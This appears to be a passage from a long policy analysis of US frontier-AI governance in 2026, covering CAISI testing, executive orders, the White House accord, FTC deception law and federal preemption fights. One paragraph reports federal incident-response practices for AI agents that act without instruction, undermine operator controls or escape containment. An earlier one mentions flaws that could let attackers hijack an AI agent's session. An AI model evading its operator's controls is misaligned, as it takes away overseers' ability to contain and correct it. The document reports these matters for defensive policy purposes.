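CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in the Commerce Department to test new models and develop standards for them. It signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute could share its findings with a company but had no power to delay a release.

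This kind of testing can produce quick results. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. But it had a strong commercial reason to fix them, so the case is weak evidence of what a company would do if the remedy were to withhold a profitable model.

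CAISI has been short of money and leadership. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director. The administration has since renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

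The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political staff could soften findings to please the industry. Others think a closer link to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Regular publication of test results would help show whether findings were being softened, because outsiders could compare them with those of other testers.

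### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Executive Order 14409 created a separate route for testing, aimed at models that are unusually good at finding or exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Anthropic had drawn attention to that danger in April, when it restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to find software flaws. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up a process that works as follows:

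1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides where the threshold lies, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
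5. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public can use the model, although many accounts describe them as a period before public release. A developer that planned to give banks and utilities access on September 1 would give the government access no earlier than August 2, and could then wait months before a general release.

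The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. If officials found a serious danger during testing, they could warn the developer, but the order would not let them stop the release. The order also leaves out dangers unrelated to computer systems, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had only modest hacking skills would not be a covered frontier model.

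CAISI has no role of its own under the order. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must consult several officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through the director of NIST. The order therefore leaves the main decisions to security agencies, which have more secret knowledge of cyberattacks than CAISI but less of a tradition of publishing their work.

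### The canceled signing in May

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21. The White House had already invited leading AI executives when it abruptly cancelled the event, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* attributes the decision to Trump's wish not to slow innovation. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, cites reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, had objected.

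*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed order as nearly identical to the draft that Politico published on May 22. BGR identifies two notable differences. The final order cut the government's maximum access period from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted.

The shorter period matters most for long tests. In the September 1 example, the government could have started work on June 3 under the draft. The two extra months would have given testers time to try many more ways around a model's safeguards and to check whether the developer's repairs worked. They would also have put the developer at a greater disadvantage, because competitors could release models in the meantime. But both limits are maximums and participation is voluntary, so a developer could have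 offered two weeks under either version.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order, according to Fortune (2026). The order required nothing of them, so they had little to lose from it.

### What the government has done since

The White House met its August 1 deadline for a framework but published none of it. Officials also declined to disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4 they discussed it with companies in a closed meeting. People familiar with that meeting told The Straits Times that the government would not test open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (*China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*).

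This exemption leaves a large gap because testing before release is especially valuable for open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model after discovering a problem, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. In practice, the exemption may change less than it seems to, because Chinese developers had little reason to volunteer for American security tests, and US agencies can download an open-weight model after its release.

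CBS News reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or even confirm that a review took place, so outsiders cannot tell how many models officials have examined, how many they designated, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

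*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework's publication, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents despite that agreement. There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons apply much less to the rules on who may take part and what happens after a test.

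In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) acts without instruction and undermines its operator's controls during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as shutting down the behavior, confirming that the agent is contained before work resumes, and notifying the government. The practices also cover escapes that injure nobody, which the state laws largely leave out.

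### The White House accord

The accord of September 29 is one page long and covers more kinds of danger than the June order. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it. All except xAI had also joined the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the first seven companies to join in 2023, did not sign. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, but by mid-November *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described him as the company's former chief executive.

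Each of the six companies agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. The accord's text contained no deadlines. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met with the companies and announced dates for each layer, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

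| Layer | What the company agreed to do | Date announced on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent unintended access to computer systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
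| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its simplest commitments, such as having an external auditor in place on January 1. The quality of the audit is harder to check. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Unlike the Illinois law, it also does not require them to publish the auditor's findings.

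Sanger writes that the companies also committed to embedding outside experts in their development work, with the power to raise an alarm. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes text from the accord that calls only for an external auditor or evaluator. A company could satisfy that with an annual visit, so the accord is weak evidence that evaluators will work inside the companies that signed it.

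### Who oversees the accord

Inside each company, the board committee is responsible for oversight. On the government side, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton shares the leadership with three other officials, including Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

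The force adopted its charter on October 15. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run its working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a senior defense official, is to build a system through which companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, and that the charter started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period would end on February 12, 2027, after Democrats take control of Congress.

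The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". The force's leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections, but named no sanction. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate investigations and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It can help enforce existing criminal and civil law, but breaking the accord does not in itself violate either.

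### Speed, expertise and access to secrets

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that legislation cannot keep up with the technology. Cairncross told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was adopted. This is a serious objection to a law that fixes particular tests or technical limits, but it has less force against the state laws, which leave such details to the developers.

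Once signed, the accord has also not moved much faster than a statute. Its first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, while California's SB 53 took effect 94 days after Governor Newsom signed it. The accord saved time mainly before the signing, because it needed no hearings or votes, whereas California spent a year on SB 53 after the veto of its predecessor. Hearings and votes take time partly because they let opponents and outside experts find faults in a proposal.

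The case for voluntary testing is stronger on expertise and access to secret information. The NSA knows about methods of attack that private auditors are not allowed to see, so it can judge whether a model is capable enough to worry intelligence agencies. Developers may also show more to testers who cannot fine them. The June order encourages this by providing for confidentiality and intellectual property protection. A regulator could be given the same access by law, as bank examiners are, but a company that expects a penalty has a reason to share only what the law requires.

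### Withdrawal, selective disclosure and weak pressure

One weakness of the approach is that a company can change its promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic's rewrite illustrates. A president can abandon an arrangement just as easily, as Trump did with Biden's order. A developer also controls much of what the public learns. It can announce a favorable review and stay silent about a bad one, and under the June framework nobody outside the process would know the bad review existed.

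Voluntary arrangements still put some pressure on companies. Ropes & Gray (2026) titled its analysis of the June order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". A developer that wants federal contracts may not feel free to refuse a test, and a bank may prefer a model that the government has examined. But the pressure is strongest on companies that sell to the government or to cautious businesses. Officials can also use it to favor an ally or punish a critic without giving reasons that a court could review.

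Other critics think the accord mainly helps the companies that signed it. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, while smaller developers would have to add them if Congress later turned the four layers into law. The accord does mention that possibility, but the argument is speculative for now because the accord imposes no cost on companies that did not sign. A law could also exempt smaller firms, as the state laws partly do.

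The companies also take a legal risk when they meet to set standards, because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The president's signature offers limited protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that federal officials' tacit approval did not give oil companies immunity. An agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend than one on when to release them, but only Congress could give the companies a clear exemption.

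### When a broken promise becomes a deceptive practice

A company can face legal consequences for a voluntary promise that misleads the people who rely on it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

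A developer might state on its website that an outside laboratory tests all its frontier models before release, then release one without the test and leave the statement up. The FTC could demand internal records, bring a complaint and seek an order against further false claims. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, some of which allow fines for a first violation.

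Vague promises are much harder to enforce than statements of fact, such as a company's claim that it has hired an auditor. A customer cannot easily show that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses. The statement also has to come from the company. The White House announced the December dates on the companies' behalf, so a case would be stronger against a signatory that repeated those dates to its own customers.

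Materiality may be harder to prove for safety promises than it was for privacy promises. People who use a model to write emails may not choose it for its protection against biological weapons, though a hospital or a bank might well choose one for its security testing. A developer that publicly withdraws a promise before departing from it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, has usually not deceived anyone about what it will do next. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to be accurate, and sometimes to promise less. A fine under SB 53, by contrast, does not require proof that the broken promise misled any customer.

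The FTC is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AI Central reports that the investigation focuses on what the companies disclosed and how they contained their AI agents, and that FTC chairman Ferguson has called the developers' safety campaign a strategy to shut out competitors. Ferguson is also a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, so he has a part in both the government's cooperation with these companies and any decision to bring a case against them.

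## Federal attempts to override state laws without Congress

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress, using lawsuits, conditions on federal money, a new reading of consumer law and pressure on state politicians. None of this has overridden a frontier AI law. The clearest effect so far was in Utah, where a frontier AI bill failed after the White House objected.

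### Why a president cannot cancel a state law

The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but does not mention presidential orders. An executive order instructs federal officials. It can override state law only where the Constitution or Congress has given the president power over the matter. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had directed state courts to carry out an international court's ruling on Mexican nationals they had convicted. The Court held that his directive did not override Texas's procedural rules, even though a treaty required the United States to comply with the ruling.

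A federal agency can override state law by regulation only within the authority Congress has given it, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). No statute gives any agency general authority over the safety of frontier models.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has made this objection to every federal move since December 2025. Days after the president signed Executive Order 14365, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban state AI regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asks the president's advisers to draft a law that would preempt state rules and directs officials to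 "check" the most burdensome state laws in the meantime, but it does not claim the authority Butler disputes.

### What Executive Order 14365 set in motion

The order, dated December 11, 2025, gave tasks to four parts of the federal government.

| Task | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: form a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Formed on January 9 |
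| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| Commerce Department: make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| FTC: explain when federal deception law overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed a statement on July 1 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | The clock starts only with the list |

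The funding condition and the FCC's task both depend on Commerce's list. The list must at least name laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The administration could try to place SB 53 in the second group, but California could still enforce the law, because the list has no legal effect of its own. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the main federal attempts mentioned neither a published list nor an FCC proceeding, which suggests this part of the order had achieved little by then.

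The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion, mainly to build internet connections. The order targets "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than construction. It cites as its legal basis the parts of the BEAD statute that govern how Commerce distributes the money. Critics object that Congress wrote those provisions to expand internet access and attached no condition about AI laws. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court held that conditions on federal grants must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. A federal appeals court held in 2018 that the first Trump administration could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authorization from Congress.

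To link state AI laws to broadband funding, the order tells Commerce to explain how differences among those laws threaten broadband projects. That would be hard to show for SB 53, since a developer's safety framework has no obvious effect on where companies lay cable. California would have a strong case in court, but a state that badly needs the money might give in before a judge ruled.

Other agencies must also consider attaching conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already has an AI law the administration opposes could qualify without repealing the law by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts, and companies could ignore the law during that time.

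Of the tasks in the order, the FCC's is aimed most directly at transparency laws, because it could produce a federal disclosure standard that preempts state ones. The order names no statute that would let the FCC, which regulates communications by wire and radio, set rules for AI developers. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the agency's blanket ban on state net-neutrality rules because the agency had given up its authority to regulate the subject. If the FCC never had authority over AI developers, its case for preempting state AI laws would be even weaker.

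### The Justice Department in court

According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the memo creating the AI Litigation Task Force cited the order's complaint about a "patchwork" of state rules. Under the order, the task force could sue on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful in the attorney general's judgment.

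The Justice Department has publicly taken part in two cases over state AI laws, both brought by xAI. In April 2026 it moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) describes this as the department's first intervention against a state AI law. In August it supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's view without making the government a party.

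On September 4 the judge in the Minnesota case denied xAI's request to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law was enacted to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI has appealed. Because the ruling was based largely on xAI's delay, it offers little guidance on whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

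The department may depend on xAI because a company can sue over its own right to free speech, but the federal government has no general power to sue on the company's behalf. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the attorney general had no implied authority to sue a city for violating individuals' constitutional rights. The government has a stronger case when it claims that a state law conflicts with a federal one, but there is no federal frontier AI statute. A free speech challenge to SB 53 would therefore probably need a developer willing to bring it.

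The department also puts less emphasis on challenging state AI laws than it did in January. The order made challenging these laws the task force's "sole responsibility". In October the department merged that task force into the new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body mainly targets foreign actors, criminal organizations and fraudsters. It also coordinates the civil suits the department brings over AI, so it can still act against a state.

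### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, was the only state law the executive order singled out. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and education, and did not deal with catastrophic risk. Developers of those systems, and the businesses that used them, had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The businesses also had to assess each system's impact and tell consumers when it was being used.

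xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. Jurist's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* counts six constitutional claims, most of them about free speech and equal protection. The company argued that building a model is an expressive act, and that Colorado was forcing it to change its training data and its standing instructions to the model to match the state's opinions. In the complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes, xAI objected to a duty to "embed the state's preferred views" in its systems.

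The Justice Department (2026) based its intervention on the Equal Protection Clause. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups defined by race or sex, while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general intervene in equal protection cases about race or sex, which may explain why the department chose this clause. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) reports that the department's complaint also challenged the disclosure rules as compelled speech, an argument that matters more for frontier laws. The department's announcement does not mention the speech argument.

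No judge ruled on any of these claims. On April 27, a magistrate judge approved a joint request from xAI and Colorado's attorney general. Under it, Colorado would not enforce the law or any replacement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend enforcement while the case continued. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, SB 26-189, on May 14.

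Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that Colorado's new law drops the duty of care against discrimination, the risk management programs and the annual impact assessments. From January 1, 2027, businesses must instead tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. After an unfavorable decision, the business has 30 days to explain the tool's role, and the person affected can ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human review the result.

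The administration was only partly responsible for this retreat. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that industry was already criticizing the law in 2025 and that legislators postponed it that August, four months before the executive order. A working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and schools then negotiated the replacement. Polis was a willing participant, and EPIC notes that he had supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. The lawsuit gave Colorado another reason to settle the matter before June 30, when the old law was due to take effect.

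The case could still produce a ruling, although EPIC expects the replacement to make some or all of the original claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them. Colorado adopted final rules for the new law in November, and xAI has 28 days from then to seek an injunction and amend its complaint, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). If xAI does so by the deadline, which falls around mid-December, businesses will have to comply from January 1, but the attorney general will have to wait for the court before enforcing the law.

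### Testing the theories on a frontier law

No one appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 as of early December 2026. A company can challenge a law before it takes effect, as xAI did in Colorado. xAI also sued California over AB 2013, a law on training data that took effect on the same day as SB 53. One plausible reason for the difference is that companies consider their training data a more valuable secret than their safety policies, which the major developers were already publishing.

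The equal protection argument against Colorado does not apply to the frontier laws, which do not classify people or regulate how models treat different groups. xAI's complaint about forced changes to a model's output also fits them poorly. Akerman compares Illinois's SB 315 to securities law because it requires developers to disclose their safety practices but does not dictate what a model may output.

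**Interstate commerce.** The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long read this as an implied limit on the states. According to the order, some state AI laws cross that limit by regulating beyond their borders. SB 53 does affect work outside California, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Courts in such cases mainly consider whether a state favors its own businesses. SB 53 does not, and several of the largest developers it covers are based in California. A challenger could still argue that the burden on commerce clearly exceeds the local benefit. That would be difficult to prove against a law that mainly requires developers to produce documents, though Illinois's annual audit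 requirement would make the argument stronger.

**Conflict with federal policy.** Stricter state laws run against the administration's stated policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework, but conflict preemption protects what Congress has enacted, and Congress has not enacted this policy. The June 2026 order on testing does not change this. It is voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that it does not directly address state regulation. A developer can both submit a model to the NSA and publish its SB 53 framework.

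The administration's best precedent is a foreign policy case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). The Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. Like SB 53, the law required disclosure, and Congress had not preempted it. A president who agreed with other countries on how developers should report dangerous models might be able to rely on *Garamendi*, but a domestic order about economic competitiveness is much further from the facts of that case.

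### Compelled speech and California's training-data law

The First Amendment is the most serious threat to transparency laws because it protects companies from some duties to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests a court might apply. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive. Intermediate scrutiny covers commercial speech, such as information about a product, and requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary. The most lenient test, named after the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision, allows the state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

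xAI's challenge to AB 2013 shows how much depends on the choice of test. The law makes developers post general summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because, as he put it in a passage that Reason (2026) reproduces, they help people decide whether to use a model. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test, and found it too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later.

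The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the group's brief for California's side, which argues that developers control what the public can learn about their models and that transparency laws help users make informed choices. At the hearing on November 18, the judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

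A win for California on AB 2013 would not determine whether SB 53 is upheld, because SB 53 requires more than facts about data. The same appeals court has blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required businesses to "opine on" harmful content. It also blocked a requirement that social media companies report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that a state could require them to disclose their existing policies. Under that reasoning, some of SB 53's requirements would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge than others.

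| Duty under SB 53 | What it asks for | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic product information | Facts such as the release date and intended uses | Low |
| Critical safety incident report | Facts about an event, plus why it qualifies | Fairly low |
| Safety framework | The company's own policies, on subjects the state chose | Moderate |
| Published summary of catastrophic risk assessments | A judgment about how dangerous a product is | High |
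| Confidential summary of risk from internal use | A judgment about a model that customers may not be able to buy | High, because the link to a sale is weaker |

California would have good arguments even for the vulnerable duties. The Ninth Circuit has struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, but those warnings required companies to express the state's view. SB 53 lets a developer that considers catastrophic risk negligible say so, as long as the statement isn't materially false or misleading. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is also easier to defend than an interest in informing consumers. The outcome would still be uncertain, and a Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind the federal courts that would hear challenges to New York's and Illinois's laws.

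### The FTC's proposed statement

On July 1, 2026, nearly four months after its deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about accuracy in AI. The FTC bases its argument on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. It argues that consumers expect a model to give them the accurate answer they asked for, so a company that secretly steers the model toward some other goal deceives them, even if it does so to obey a state law. The FTC (2026) concludes that a law such as Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Steptoe points out that this extends deception law from what companies say about their products to how they design them.

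In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC accepts that a company may avoid deceiving people by disclosing its model's aims. If a state requires a developer to adjust a hiring model's rankings to reduce differences between men and women, the developer can obey both the state law and Section 5 by explaining the adjustment to employers. The FTC would then have to show that the state law obstructs Congress's purpose in Section 5, which was to stop businesses from misleading people, not to guarantee a particular kind of accuracy.

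EPIC (2026) argued in its comments that complying with a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and other critics objected in a joint comment (EFF, 2026) that the agency would become the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment. They also warned that such a vague standard would help officials pressure developers informally, a practice known as jawboning. A company might change its model to avoid an investigation even if the FTC would have lost in court.

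On November 29, Broadband Breakfast still described the FTC statement as proposed. A final version would tell companies how the FTC intends to enforce the law, but it would not have the force of a regulation. Courts would decide for themselves whether a state law conflicts with Section 5. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's stated view that its labeling rules preempted state injury suits.

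This theory poses little threat to frontier transparency laws, because they do not require a model to give any particular answer. A developer may choose to make its model refuse questions about building weapons, but it would normally describe such safeguards in its published framework, and disclosure is the FTC's own remedy for deception. The agency also does not object to measures that prevent cyberattacks, according to Spencer Fane (2026).

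### The White House letter on Utah's HB 286

The administration had more success in Utah, where it did not need a legal argument because the bill had not yet passed. HB 286, by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, resembled SB 53. It used the same computing threshold and placed the heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. The bill also went beyond SB 53 by requiring child protection plans for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach.

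A Utah House committee approved HB 286, an AI bill, without a dissenting vote. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The unanimous committee vote and the letter's timing make it likely that the White House contributed to the bill's failure, although Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year and many bills fail there without federal opposition.

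The White House called the bill unfixable, so Fiefia had no amendment to offer that would satisfy it. The White House's objection also covered the bill's child protection plans. Under Executive Order 14365, the administration's proposal to Congress was not to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, but that limit did not restrict what officials could oppose in a state legislature.

Fiefia suffered no obvious political harm. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, although local issues may have mattered more to voters than AI. Democratic leaders have less reason than Republicans to fear a Republican president's disapproval. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act six weeks after the Utah letter, and Illinois enacted its stricter law in July. If the administration's pressure works mainly on Republicans, Democratic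 states will write most of the frontier AI rules that developers have to follow.

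## Proposals in Congress for a moratorium or a national framework

Congress, unlike the president, can override state AI laws. Between 2025 and June 2026, supporters of preemption offered increasing concessions to persuade Congress to do so. They first proposed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, without federal safety rules. By June 2026, the leading draft would have overridden only state laws on model development, for three years, in exchange for federal safety duties and audits. None of the proposals has become law.

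### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed the moratorium as part of a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except laws that applied beyond AI or made AI easier to adopt. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the federal replacement for these laws as "essentially nothing". No state had yet enacted a frontier AI law, but the moratorium would have kept California, New York and Illinois from enforcing the ones they later adopted until 2035.

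Supporters chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Everything in such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on $500 million of new broadband money. To win more votes, Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, both Republicans, then agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so companies could have argued that almost any of these laws was not exempt.

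Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it once they knew they had lost, so the margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption.

### The defense bill

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Opponents would have had to hold up military pay and weapons programs to stop it there. Trump supported the idea, and the Washington Legal Foundation quotes his demand that month for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes.

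The leaders published no text, so states could not tell which laws they would lose or for how long, and undecided members could not point to a federal safety rule offered in return. Members of both parties objected. On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defense bill was not the best place for preemption, and Congress passed the bill without it. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

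### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for the legislation that the executive order had called for. In it, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under the order, Trump's advisers were to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The child safety exemption was a concession, since the original moratorium had none.

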